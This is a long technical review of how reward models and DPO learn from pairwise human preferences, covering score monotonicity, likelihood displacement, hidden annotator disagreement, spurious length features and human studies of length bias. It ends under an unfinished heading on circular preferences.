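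The condition that Bareilles and colleagues found for individual scores involves a table with a row and a column for every possible answer to a prompt. The number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length, so the researchers consider it highly unlikely that any language model trained on comparisons meets the condition.

### Features that keep scores monotone

Fageot and colleagues looked for features that would let a model score new answers without this defect. They prove that a model with a single feature is monotone only if the feature takes at most one positive value and one negative value, besides zero. Length relative to the average is therefore a poor candidate for the only feature, because all the longer-than-average answers would need to have the same length, and so would all the shorter-than-average ones.

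Their solution is a class of features they call diffusion embeddings, where an embedding is the list of numbers that describes an answer. To check whether an embedding qualifies, we write the overlaps between all the answers in a square table, add a positive number λ to each diagonal entry, and invert the matrix. For every positive λ, the inverse must have no positive entries off the diagonal, and each of its rows must have a positive sum. The example fails because the sum of b's row has the same sign as λ − 1, which is negative for λ below 1.

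The condition has a physical interpretation. Each answer is like a metal block whose temperature is its score. Rods conduct heat between the blocks, and every block loses some heat to its surroundings. The off-diagonal entries give how well the rods conduct, and the row sums give the rates of heat loss. A vote for a over b pumps heat from b to a. Taking heat from b also cools a through the rods, but heat leaks away along the route, so this cooling never exceeds the warming from the delivered heat, and a cannot end up colder. In the example that fails, b would have to gain heat from its surroundings as it got hotter.

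Categories satisfy the condition, so a model is monotone if it gives each answer the score of its category plus an individual correction. Sorting answers into short, medium and long would therefore be safe, but using an exact word count is not. Combining two sets of categories, such as length and topic, can break the guarantee even if each set is safe alone, as Fageot and colleagues show with an example of five answers. For any given set of comparisons, making the individual corrections important enough relative to the shared features restores monotonicity, but the model then learns less about answers that nobody has compared.

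Their simulations suggest that monotonicity rarely arises by chance. They generated random features for 2 to 15 answers, with 1 to 15 features each, and the features were much less likely to guarantee monotonicity when answers outnumbered features. Adding an individual score for each answer helped considerably. In reward models, answers far outnumber features, since there are thousands of features but an almost unlimited number of possible answers.

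Two more simulations measured accuracy. In the first, with 25 answers and 500 comparisons, a model that combined shared features with individual scores had smaller average errors over 100 runs than models that used only one of the two. In the second, with 20 answers, 10 categories and 1,000 runs, a model that used the categories needed far fewer comparisons than the plain Bradley–Terry model to reach the same error. Both tests favoured the models that did best, because the simulated scores came from the same kind of model.

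### When shared features override a unanimous vote

Shared features can also make a fully trained model contradict a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example in which three answers have the values 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature. A linear score can rank them in increasing or decreasing order of that feature, but it can never put the middle one first. If the feature were length and everyone liked medium answers best, the model could not learn this.

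The fit can go wrong even when a suitable linear score exists. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that the usual training method can rank b above a even when every voter prefers a and each voter's own ranking comes from a linear score. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, asked whether more flexible scores would help. Nasipuri and colleagues report that replacing the linear score with a polynomial of limited degree does not solve the problem. Choosing comparisons that evenly cover all directions of the feature space makes the model's ranking agree with unanimous votes under idealised assumptions, but the ranking may still contradict majority votes.

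Nasipuri and colleagues instead add an individual correction to each answer's score and keep the corrections as small as possible. This makes every ranking possible, much as individual corrections helped with monotonicity. But nobody knows the right correction for an answer a chatbot has just written, so the researchers also train the linear part to make fewer mistakes without the corrections. On one dataset of real preferences, this reduced violations of unanimous and majority preferences by 16% compared with the usual fit.

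### Why DPO can make a preferred answer less likely

Bareilles and colleagues looked for failures of monotonicity in six Llama models, in three sizes from 1 to 8 billion parameters, each with and without earlier training to follow instructions. They trained the models with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated answers, and compared the scores of both answers before and after each step. The preferred answer's score sometimes fell, and the rejected answer's sometimes rose. Models without instruction training tended to do better, though not reliably.

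Other researchers had already noticed that DPO can lower the probability of preferred answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It can happen because DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Suppose the preferred answer drops from 10% to 5% and the rejected one from 10% to 1%. The loss improves because the preferred answer is now five times as likely as the rejected one, but 14 percentage points of probability have moved to answers that nobody compared.

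Razin and colleagues reproduced the effect with a single prompt and one-word answers. They asked models whether they agreed with a statement and trained them to prefer one word over another. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, on average over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". They call the first kind of displacement catastrophic and the second benign.

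The explanation resembles the example with a, b and c. A language model represents each word by a list of numbers, and training increases the probability of words whose lists overlap with the difference between the preferred word's list and the rejected word's. "No" and "Never" have similar lists, so subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share. The remainder may overlap with the list for "Yes" and so make "Yes" more probable, just as preferring a long answer to a very long one favoured an answer of average length.

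For longer answers, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal states over all the words of each answer and calculate

similarity = overlap of preferred and rejected sums − overlap of the preferred sum with itself

This is the quantity from the earlier example with its sign reversed, so a high value predicts that the preferred answer will become less likely. Razin and colleagues tested this by training three models on groups of 512 pairs with different levels of similarity. In every model, the probability of the preferred answers fell more in groups with higher similarity and rose in the least similar groups. Pal and colleagues had earlier suggested, in *Smaug* (2024), that pairs whose wording differs very little cause the falls, but Razin and colleagues found that differences in wording did not predict the falls.

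A longer rejected answer tends to increase the similarity, because internal states nearly always overlap positively (in over 99% of cases for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback). If all the internal states were identical, the similarity would be positive exactly when the rejected answer was longer. Razin and colleagues found that pairs with high similarity often had a longer rejected answer. Votes for the shorter answer may therefore be the most likely to lower the chosen answer's score. This could make them less effective at countering DPO's known tendency to lengthen answers, though the experiments did not test that.

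*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reviews other explanations. One is that developers often train a model to imitate the preferred answers before they use DPO. Any later change must then, on average, lower the log-probability of the answers the model would have written at the start, which resemble the preferred answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models without the imitation phase. Another explanation is the squeezing effect, in which DPO shifts probability from nearly all answers to whichever one was already most likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows this pattern in Pythia-410M, a small model, where preferred and rejected answers both became less likely even as the gap between them improved.

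### Attempts to prevent the fall

The most common fix adds a term to the loss that rewards the model for keeping preferred answers likely. Pal and colleagues proposed a penalty of this kind, and several later methods use similar terms. Razin and colleagues compared such a term with a change to the data in an experiment where displacement was clearly harmful.

They trained two models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of answers that the models had written themselves. In over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so the preferred and rejected answers were very similar. Although training had no other goal than refusal, Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from refusing 74.4% of the requests to refusing 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The extra term prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity raised refusals further, and keeping up to 15% gave similar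 results, but with more than that the refusal rate dropped again. (They adjusted the similarity for length before filtering, so as not to select pairs by length.)

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the penalty for drifting from the original model. DPO's derivation assumes that this penalty covers every possible answer, but they prove that a penalty covering only the answers in the dataset gives exactly the same loss. Under that narrower penalty, the best policy gives every answer in the dataset, including the preferred ones, at most 37% of its original probability, as long as some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward.

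SquaredPO, an alternative to DPO, strengthens the penalty on an answer as its probability falls. In a test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a dataset of summaries, 99.63% of the preferred summaries that became less likely during the first pass through the data under DPO kept becoming less likely in each of the next three passes. Under SquaredPO, 4.21% did. The figure for DPO varies a lot, though. In a second test with a smaller model and different data, it was 35.57%, compared with 1.64% for SquaredPO.

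The benefits for quality are less clear. GPT-4 judged the trained models' summaries against those of the original model:

| Passes through the data | Win rate with DPO | Win rate with SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided the damage from long training but barely improved on the original model, and after one pass DPO did slightly better. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings, so other settings might improve SquaredPO's results. The probability of preferred summaries still fell with SquaredPO, though by less than with DPO. Their theory gives a condition that is necessary for preventing displacement but may not be sufficient.

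### How often it matters

Leaderboards that give each chatbot a separate score avoid the problem. Many researchers have seen preferred answers become less likely during DPO training, but the consequences depend on which answers become more likely instead. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO often improves how well models follow general instructions, which suggests that the drop is often harmless for that kind of task.

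The risk is greater when few answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several studies found DPO tends to worsen performance on mathematics and reasoning, where probability taken from a correct answer can easily go to a wrong one. Its method, ComPO, treats pairs differently when the model can hardly tell the two answers apart.

Developers can also prevent most of the drop without a new method. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), adding a term that keeps the probability of preferred answers high largely prevented the drop, although the study did not run the same training without it. The paper also cites a comparison by Li (2026) in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after correction for the number of tests, so a different loss may bring little general improvement even if it helps in particular cases.

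None of these experiments measured how often a vote lowers the winner's score in a separate reward model. Developers could measure this by comparing each winner's score before and after a training step, as Bareilles and colleagues did for DPO. Scoring some answers outside the pair as well would show whether the winner's score also fell relative to theirs.

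## Experiments with simulated annotators whose preferences are known

Researchers can't look up a real annotator's true preference, so it is hard to tell whether a model has learned it. In a simulation, they choose the preference, and a program uses it to pick one item from each pair. A model learns from these picks, and any difference between the learned preference and the chosen one is an error. Researchers have simulated annotators who want different lengths, and annotators who judge by quality alone when irrelevant features are correlated with quality.

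### Hot and iced coffee

Dumoulin and colleagues first tested a case where the usual method should work. Their simulated annotator liked numbers near −2.5 and numbers near 2.5, on a scale from −10 to 10. A small neural network trained on 32,768 comparisons of random pairs recovered both peaks in the annotator's preferences.

The next experiment replaced this annotator with two. If the scale is coffee temperature, one annotator likes iced coffee, near −2.5, and makes 40% of the choices. The other likes hot coffee, near 2.5, and makes 60%. The data do not record who made each choice. A model trained on these choices learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator enjoys. In many pairs the two annotators had strong but opposite preferences, so the pooled choices were split near 50%, which a model with one score per coffee can only treat as indifference.

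In this small example, a model that assumed two annotators recovered both sets of preferences, even without data on who made each choice. But this required specifying the number of groups in advance, and the same approach failed when applied to language.

### Short and long sentences

For the language experiment, Dumoulin and colleagues trained three language models on parts of a standard text collection. The first learned from sentences of fewer than 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), the second from sentences of up to 20, and the third from sentences of 30 to 50. The second and third models served as annotators. Each tended to pick the sentence it rated more probable, with an adjustment for length. The first model supplied 32,768 sentence pairs and then learned from their choices.

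When the researchers picked one of the two annotators at random to make each choice, the trained model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator's own model did. The researchers then replaced the two annotators with a single one who liked both short and long sentences but not medium ones. This time the trained model correctly learned to write both short and long sentences.

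Both datasets combine a taste for short sentences and a taste for long ones in equal parts, and in both a short sentence beats a long one about half the time. They differ when a medium sentence is compared with a short one. The single annotator, who likes both extremes, picks the short sentence. With two annotators, the one who likes short sentences also picks the short one, but the one who likes long sentences picks the medium one because it is longer. Medium sentences therefore win many more comparisons in the dataset with two annotators.

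### How the choice rule can create a preference for brevity

Without the adjustment for length, the annotator prefers sentence A to sentence B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)), where p is the probability that the annotator's language model assigns to a sentence. This is the Bradley–Terry model with log p as the score. Under this rule, even the annotator trained on long sentences preferred a short sentence to a long one about 97% of the time.

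A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks with every token. If each token has a probability of 1 in 20, a sentence of 15 tokens is about 10³² times as probable as one of 40 tokens. A model trained on long sentences will give a very low probability to a sentence ending after 15 tokens, but even if that makes the short sentence 10¹² times less probable, it is still about 10²⁰ times as probable as the long one.

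The adjusted rule raises each probability to the power of 1 / (number of tokens), which gives a typical probability per token. In the same example, the chance of picking the short sentence falls to about 14%. In the experiment it fell from 97% to about 5%. For the annotator trained on sentences of all lengths, it fell from 99% to 36%.

Dumoulin and colleagues consider the plain rule unrealistic, because people have no reason to prefer short sentences just because fewer of them are possible, and preferences in real datasets lean slightly towards longer answers. Researchers who build annotators from language models could easily introduce a very large preference for brevity accidentally.

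### Pooled choices follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a model with a single score learns from annotators who disagree. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is not in the model's input, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. Instructions differ, for example, in a public dataset that combines judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness.

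They proved that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data ranks answers by their Borda count, here the average share of annotators who prefer an answer to each of the others. This follows because the best fit matches each answer's predicted wins to its actual wins. If annotators see all pairs equally often, an answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, and therefore more actual wins.

The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose a question has a brief answer, a long one and a very long one, and 60% of annotators always prefer the shorter of two answers. The other 40% rank the long answer first, the very long one second and the brief one last.

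| Answer | Preferred to brief | Preferred to long | Preferred to very long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Long | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Very long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers the brief answer to each of the others, but the long answer has the highest average win rate because everybody prefers it to the very long one. The fitted scores are 1.55 for long, 1.24 for brief and 0 for very long. The model predicts that 58% of annotators would choose long over brief, but only 40% would. The majority preferences contain no cycle, as in Xing's example of uneven attention.

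The annotators who prefer brevity could put the brief answer first by falsely claiming to prefer the very long answer to the long one, which would lower the long answer's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that pooling gives annotators this incentive to misreport. The incentive exists even when answers share no features, unlike the one in the earlier example, where a vote lowered the winner's score.

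The Borda count also helps to explain the lukewarm coffee. The experiment drew temperatures evenly from the whole scale, including many that were too cold or too hot for both annotators. I estimate roughly that each annotator would prefer coffee halfway between the two favourites to about three quarters of all temperatures. The annotator who likes hot coffee would prefer their favourite to nearly every other temperature, but the other annotator would prefer it to only about half of them, which also averages about 75%.

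### The ranking depends on which answers people compared

In the example with three answers, the long answer ranks first only if very long answers make up more than a fifth of the answers that annotators see. If developers filtered out most of the very long answers before collecting comparisons, the brief answer would rank first, even though the annotators' opinions of the brief and long answers had not changed.

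*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO has the same weakness, even with unlimited data. In one of the paper's examples, two equally large groups disagree about which of two answers is better. Raising a third answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the first two.

Another of their examples concerns summary length. One group strongly favours long summaries, an equally large group strongly favours short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Averaged over the groups, short and long summaries are worth 1.33 points each and medium ones 1 point, but DPO ranks medium first. The effect is very small, however. If all three lengths are equally common, medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons with the other two lengths, and short and long ones win 49.8%. A model trained on these choices would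 hardly change how often it wrote each length, so the example shows that DPO can get the order wrong, but not that the resulting damage must be large.

Shirali and colleagues also built an example from real opinions. They used 5,101 people's answers to a survey question about buying an electric car to estimate how much three political groups favoured each option, then calculated the ranking that pooled comparisons would give. "Not too likely" came first, although it was only the second or third choice of every group. A moderate change in the mix of alternatives put a different option first.

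Whether the Borda count gives the wrong answer depends on what the score is for. Shirali and colleagues argue that it should measure the average value over all users, which reflects how much each person cares. On that view, the majority can be wrong too. If 60% of people slightly prefer a brief answer and 40% badly need the long one, the long one should win. But they prove that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons, because different strengths of preference can produce the same choices.

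Ratings can in principle avoid this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to ratings by least squares recovers the average value even with hidden context, provided the ratings report each person's value on a common scale. Real annotators, however, use rating scales very differently from one another, which was a reason for choosing comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) criticises the reliance on two-way comparisons and argues for three-way ones.

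### Can a model learn length from annotators who ignore it?

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) argue that DPO and reward models will generally put weight on spurious features even when annotators agree and only quality affects their choices. Spurious features are properties, such as length, that correlate with quality in the training data without being part of it.

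Two features are enough to show how this could happen. For each pair, subtract the rejected answer's features from the preferred answer's. This gives a lead in quality and a lead in length, which may be negative. Choose the units so that the average square of each lead is 1. Three numbers then describe the training data:

- m, the preferred answers' average lead in quality;
- n, their average lead in length;
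- r, the average product of the two leads, which is positive if the better answer of a pair tends to be the longer one.

The model's score is a weight times quality plus another weight times length. As long as score differences stay small, the Bradley–Terry loss is nearly quadratic, and with unlimited data its minimum satisfies

quality weight + r × length weight = 2m

r × quality weight + length weight = 2n

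(Here β, which multiplies the score difference in DPO, is 1.) Solving for the weight on length gives

length weight = 2 × (n − r × m) / (1 − r²)

Moya and colleagues call the part that comes from n "mean spurious bias". It is positive whenever preferred answers are longer on average. The part that comes from r × m is "causal–spurious leakage", which arises because length and quality vary together.

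| Case | m | n | r | Quality weight | Length weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean bias only | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Leakage only | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.53 | −0.27 |
| Both, cancelling out | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Both, with longer winners | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

In the second row, better answers tend to be longer, but preferred answers are no longer than rejected ones on average. This can only happen if the shorter answer tends to win when quality is equal, so the model learns a negative weight for length.

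Moya and colleagues prove that the length weight is nonzero if either n or r is nonzero, unless the two parts cancel exactly. They set these exceptions aside because they make up a vanishingly small share of all possible datasets. But annotators who choose by quality alone can produce such a dataset. If the length gap between two answers is on average r times the quality gap, the answers these annotators prefer are longer by exactly r × m, and the length weight is zero, as in the third row of the table.

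This agrees with an earlier theorem by Dumoulin and colleagues, which shows that the best-fitting scores match the annotator's preferences if the annotator chooses as the model assumes. So if annotators judge by quality alone, and the model can measure quality as well as they can, it should put no weight on length given unlimited data. The claim that such annotators still teach a model to favor length needs a further condition.

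### When the model sees quality less clearly than the annotator

One plausible condition is that the model measures quality imprecisely. An expert may know that a proof is correct, while a reward model detects some signs of correctness and misses others. In the third row, the model receives quality plus random noise of the same size, which raises the average square of the quality feature from 1 to 2 and leaves everything else the same. The weight on the quality feature falls from 0.40 to 0.17, and the weight on length rises from 0 to 0.11.

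The annotators still ignore length, and more data of the same kind would not change the weights. Length receives weight because it helps predict the part of quality that is missing from the model's inputs. Without the length term, the model would predict the choices in the training data less accurately.

Stopping training early can also leave a positive weight on length, so the model rewards longer answers. At the start of training, each weight moves in proportion to the preferred answers' average lead on that feature, so both quality and length gain weight. Training corrects for the overlap between them only later. In the third row, if training takes many small steps, the length weight rises to about 0.08, when the quality weight is about 0.25, and then falls back to zero.

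One of Moya and colleagues' experiments is consistent with this. The simulated annotators used only the five genuine features, but the model also saw five spurious features correlated with them. The total weight on the spurious features rose above its predicted value and then drifted down, but was still too high after 15,000 training steps. In another set of runs, the simulated annotators chose partly by the spurious features. Those runs confirm the formula, with a correction for larger score differences, but do not test annotators who ignore such features.

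### What happens when the correlation breaks

A weight on length does no harm as long as longer answers remain better to the same degree. Moya and colleagues show that when that relationship changes, the damage is, to a first approximation, proportional to the weight on the spurious feature times the change in that feature's average lead.

In the example with blurred quality, the better answer leads by 0.046 points on average during training, of which 0.011 comes from length. If length is no longer correlated with quality, the lead shrinks to 0.034. If the correlation reverses, so that worse answers are longer by the same amount, the lead shrinks to 0.023, half its original size. A larger training set makes the estimated weights more precise but does not prevent this loss, because the estimates converge to weights that still reward length.

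Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network to pick the better of two items, each with a hidden quality. Each item had ten genuine features, which tracked quality with noise, and eleven spurious ones, including a shortcut that tracked quality very closely. A fixed random network scrambled all the features together, so the model had to learn which information to use. When the researchers reversed the spurious correlations after training, the model picked the better item only about 25% of the time, far worse than guessing. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs did not help.

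They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, with DPO on 5,000 pairs of invented hotels. A hotel's true value depended on its price, distance, star rating and amenities. Its street number, the age of the building, the size of the lobby and the number of employees did not matter, but in training they went almost perfectly with value. The researchers then tested the model on 2,000 new pairs under each of three conditions:

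| Irrelevant details in the test | Share of correct choices |
|---|---|
| Go with value, as in training | 92% |
| Unrelated to value | 74% |
| Reversed | 64% |

The model had clearly learned to use the irrelevant details, but it had also learned something about value, since it did better than chance when those details favoured the worse hotel. The training labels always favoured the better hotel, so annotator mistakes cannot explain the result. A likelier explanation is that the model had to work out a hotel's value from several facts and the user's needs, whereas it could get nearly the same information directly from any one of the irrelevant details.

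Length was not among the irrelevant details, so the step from hotels to long answers is an analogy. It is a reasonable one, because length is also easy to detect and often goes with quality. But the correlation in the hotel data was 0.99, and the link between length and quality in real answers is surely much weaker, which should make length a less tempting shortcut. (As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose adding pairs of equal quality with random labels to the training data.)

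### Limits of simulated annotators

A simulated annotator follows a rule set by the researcher, and the results can depend heavily on that rule, as the drop from 97% to 5% shows. Dumoulin and colleagues say that which rule people follow is an empirical question, and recommend looking to mathematical psychology for answers. Their simulated annotators also never skim a long answer, get tired, or lose track of an argument. If people pay less attention to pairs that take longer to read, neither set of experiments would show it.

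The researcher also decides what counts as quality. A street number has nothing to do with how good a hotel is, but extra words in an answer may be padding, a useful example, or both. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that genuine and spurious features are entangled in real preference data, so they built their own data.

Dumoulin and colleagues also chose to split their annotators into two camps whose preferences hardly overlap. A population in which most people like medium-length answers would not cause the same trouble. They drew all the pairs before training began, whereas developers often alternate between collecting choices and training. Scale matters too, since their 32,768 comparisons cover a tiny fraction of the possible sentences from a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Dumoulin and colleagues find it puzzling that so few comparisons steer a language model as well as they do.

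A simulation also cannot show which preferences produced a real dataset. If half of the annotators choose the longer answer in a pair, they may all be indifferent to length, or half may strongly prefer longer answers and half shorter ones. Anonymous choices on that one pair look the same in both cases. Developers could begin to distinguish the cases by recording who made each choice and asking the same people about many pairs.

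## Experiments on how people weigh length when they compare

Experiments with people address two questions that simulations leave open. The first is whether people prefer long answers for their length or for the information that usually comes with it. The second is whether one person's choices can be circular, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. Recent studies provide a fair amount of evidence on the first question. Psychologists have debated the second since 1969, mostly using choices between gambles, and nobody seems to have tested it with AI answers.

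### Length or the information it carries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained models on people's comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. To limit the influence of length, they kept only posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, but the models still learned to write longer summaries. People preferred the largest model's summaries to the human-written ones about 70% of the time. Using a regression that included the ratio of the two lengths, the researchers estimated that this figure would be about 65% for summaries of equal length.

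An adjustment like this also removes the benefit of any useful detail in the longer summaries. To find out whether people want more words or more content, researchers need longer text that adds no information. Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, made such text for photographs that people had described in a sentence. A language model wrote two longer versions of each description. The "verbose" version repeated the same information in more words, while the "composite" version combined five people's descriptions. For a picture of three girls playing a video game, the composite version adds that they are using a Nintendo Wii with wheels. The verbose version includes the phrase "a total of three girls who are engaged in the activity".

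Thirty participants, recruited online, each saw 30 pictures with two descriptions and chose the description they would rather have if they couldn't see the picture. They preferred composite descriptions to verbose ones of matched length. In a regression that also included length, the verbose version had a disadvantage of 1.40 on the log-odds scale (p < 0.001). Participants also preferred the composite version to the original sentence, by 1.85 (p = 0.01). Differences in readability and word frequency did not explain the results.

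So people respond to information when descriptions are equally long. It is less clear whether they would ignore length unprompted, because the instructions warned them that a long description may contain less information than a short one. Kapur and colleagues added the warning because annotators often use length as a shortcut. The verbose sentences were also stilted, and participants may have disliked the style as much as the lack of content. Comparing the verbose version with the original is the most direct test of length alone, but the paper gives no coefficient for description type in that comparison. It reports weak evidence (p = 0.057) that people tended to prefer whichever of the two seemed more specific.

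The same study suggests why people might be tempted to use length as a shortcut. Kapur and colleagues measured how well each description picked out its own picture from 5,000, using a model that scores how well a text matches an image. Longer descriptions picked out the right picture more precisely when people had written them, but not when the language model had. Asking the language model to be concise made its descriptions shorter and, if anything, slightly more precise. The length of a chatbot's text could therefore mislead readers who have learned from human writing that more words mean more information.

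### What happened when the worse answer was longer

The lawyers in the *JudgmentBench* study give a better idea of how people judge without a warning. The better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, so always picking the longer output would have recovered the intended order far more often than the 67% the lawyers achieved.

Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the original 51 lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again. They kept the better output and had the language model write the worse one again at greater length. If the better output had 1,500 words and the worse one 1,000, the new version of the worse one had about 2,000. The lawyers then mostly preferred the worse output:

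| Pair | Better output won when it was longer | Better output won when it was shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent against good | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All 300 pairs | 70.3% | 43.7% |

If being longer helps the better output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and nothing else changed, then length accounts for about 66% of the better output's original advantage over an even split. On the Bradley–Terry scale, being longer adds about 0.56 points and being better adds about 0.30. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 12 lawyers, and the 95% interval for length's share runs from about 44% to 94%.

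The lawyers may still have had good reasons for their choices, since a language model that has to write twice as much about a contract will probably raise some additional points that a lawyer may well value. Yang and colleagues say they cannot separate length bias from real differences in quality. The labels "excellent" and "intermediate" also describe what the researchers asked the model for, which may not match what it produced.

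Less experienced lawyers chose the nominally better output more often in the original comparisons. Those with four to seven years of practice did so 74% of the time, compared with 56% for those with at least twenty years. The better output was nearly always the longer one, so senior lawyers may have been less impressed by length. They may instead have been worse at recognising good legal work, though that would be odd. The data don't show which explanation is right.

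### Longer, or how much longer

Whether a length preference can produce cycles depends on how it grows with the difference in length. In the original comparisons, the better output won 64.0% of the time when the two lengths differed by less than about 340 words, and 65.7% when they differed by more than 960. If each extra word strengthened the preference by a fixed amount, the second percentage should have been much higher, particularly since pairs with large differences in length also tended to differ more in quality. Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of the size of the difference in length (p = 0.206) and suggest that the lawyers may have responded mainly to which output was longer.

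If so, their choices would not fit a single set of scores. For example, suppose three outputs get steadily longer, each is 0.4 points worse in quality than the one before, and being longer adds 0.56 points however large the difference in length. Each output then beats the one before it by 0.56 − 0.4 = 0.16 points, winning 54% of the time. But the first beats the third by 0.8 − 0.56 = 0.24 points, winning 56% of the time. This is the same narrow cycle as in the earlier example of a preference that levels off, and it appears whenever the quality step is between 0.28 and 0.56 points.

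The evidence for a flat bonus is only suggestive. Each group of pairs contained about 380 comparisons, so the win rates could be off by about five percentage points either way. Nobody varied the length gap while holding the content fixed. Readers may tire of very long documents, which would hide a preference for length that grows with the gap.

### When clinicians compare medical answers

The raters in the clinical study, where winning answers tended to be longer, were also experts. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 blind comparisons between answers from language models and rated the answers for accuracy, harmlessness and other qualities.

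*Preferred, Not Safer* compares how well different properties predict 5,168 of these choices, using a measure of fit where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Length, clarity and completeness together reached 0.588, slightly more than the 0.551 for accuracy and harmlessness. This is weak evidence about length itself, because the first group also includes the clinicians' own ratings of clarity and completeness, and a complete answer is usually better medicine. The two groups overlap a great deal in what they predict, since together they reached only 0.731.

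The individual votes look less worrying than the study's title suggests. Clinicians chose the answer they had rated less accurate in only 2.1% of comparisons, and the one they had rated more harmful in 4.0%. But in 46% of comparisons they had not rated the chosen answer less harmful than the other, usually because the two ratings were equal, so those choices must have depended on something else. Length could strongly influence those votes without any clinician knowingly choosing a longer answer over a safer one. The risk is that the ratings themselves miss errors in long answers. Long answers received failing marks for accuracy about twice as often as short ones (50% against 24%), although this may be because difficult cases need longer answers.

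### How much of each answer people read

People may also prefer longer answers because they don't read everything. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) studied how annotators read by blurring the text of 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, so that annotators had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. Each of the 300 annotators judged ten pairs, and three people judged each pair.

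On average, the annotators paused for at least 160 milliseconds on only 55% of the words in the answers. People skip many short and predictable words in ordinary reading too, but here the skipped words clustered near the ends of answers, particularly rejected ones. Annotators often seem to have made up their minds partway through.

They also gave more attention to the answer they eventually chose. They returned to it in 38% of trials, compared with 25% for the rejected one. Of those who went back to anything, 74% finished on their chosen answer, as if to confirm the decision.

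Someone who stops halfway through an answer can see how much text is left without knowing what it says, which may lead them to prefer longer answers. A mistake near the end of a long answer would also be easy to miss. But de Langis and colleagues did not test whether length affected participants' choices. Chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, at 142 words against 130. The researchers left out the longest tenth of the items, and some participants complained that the mouse slowed them down, so annotators with longer texts and a normal screen might skip more.

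The lawyers can hardly have read everything either. Half of their comparisons took less than two minutes, yet the outputs in a typical pair differed in length by about 600 words, and reading 600 words takes longer than that. Each output appeared in two comparisons, so the lawyers could sometimes rely on memory. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons may be quick partly because people use shortcuts such as choosing the longer output.

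### Tversky's gambles

In theory, a person who compares options attribute by attribute can end up choosing in a circle. Tversky's 1969 experiment tried to make this happen with five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7 in 24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8 in 24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9 in 24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10 in 24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11 in 24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

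Each card gave a gamble's prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the shaded part of a circle. The chances for neighbouring gambles looked almost the same, so Tversky expected people to ignore the difference and take the larger prize, choosing a over b, b over c, and so on. The difference in chances between a and e was obvious, and he expected people to choose e. An annotator who overlooks a gap of 80 words but notices one of 160 would behave similarly.

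Tversky first screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who showed some tendency towards this pattern. Over five sessions, each of them chose between every pair 20 times. Six of the eight showed the predicted pattern to some degree. The experiment shows that such people may exist, but because of the screening it gives little evidence of how common they are. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne pointed out that Tversky's statistical test was flawed. With a corrected test, they found clear evidence against transitive majorities for only one of the eight.

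### Circular preferences or changing ones

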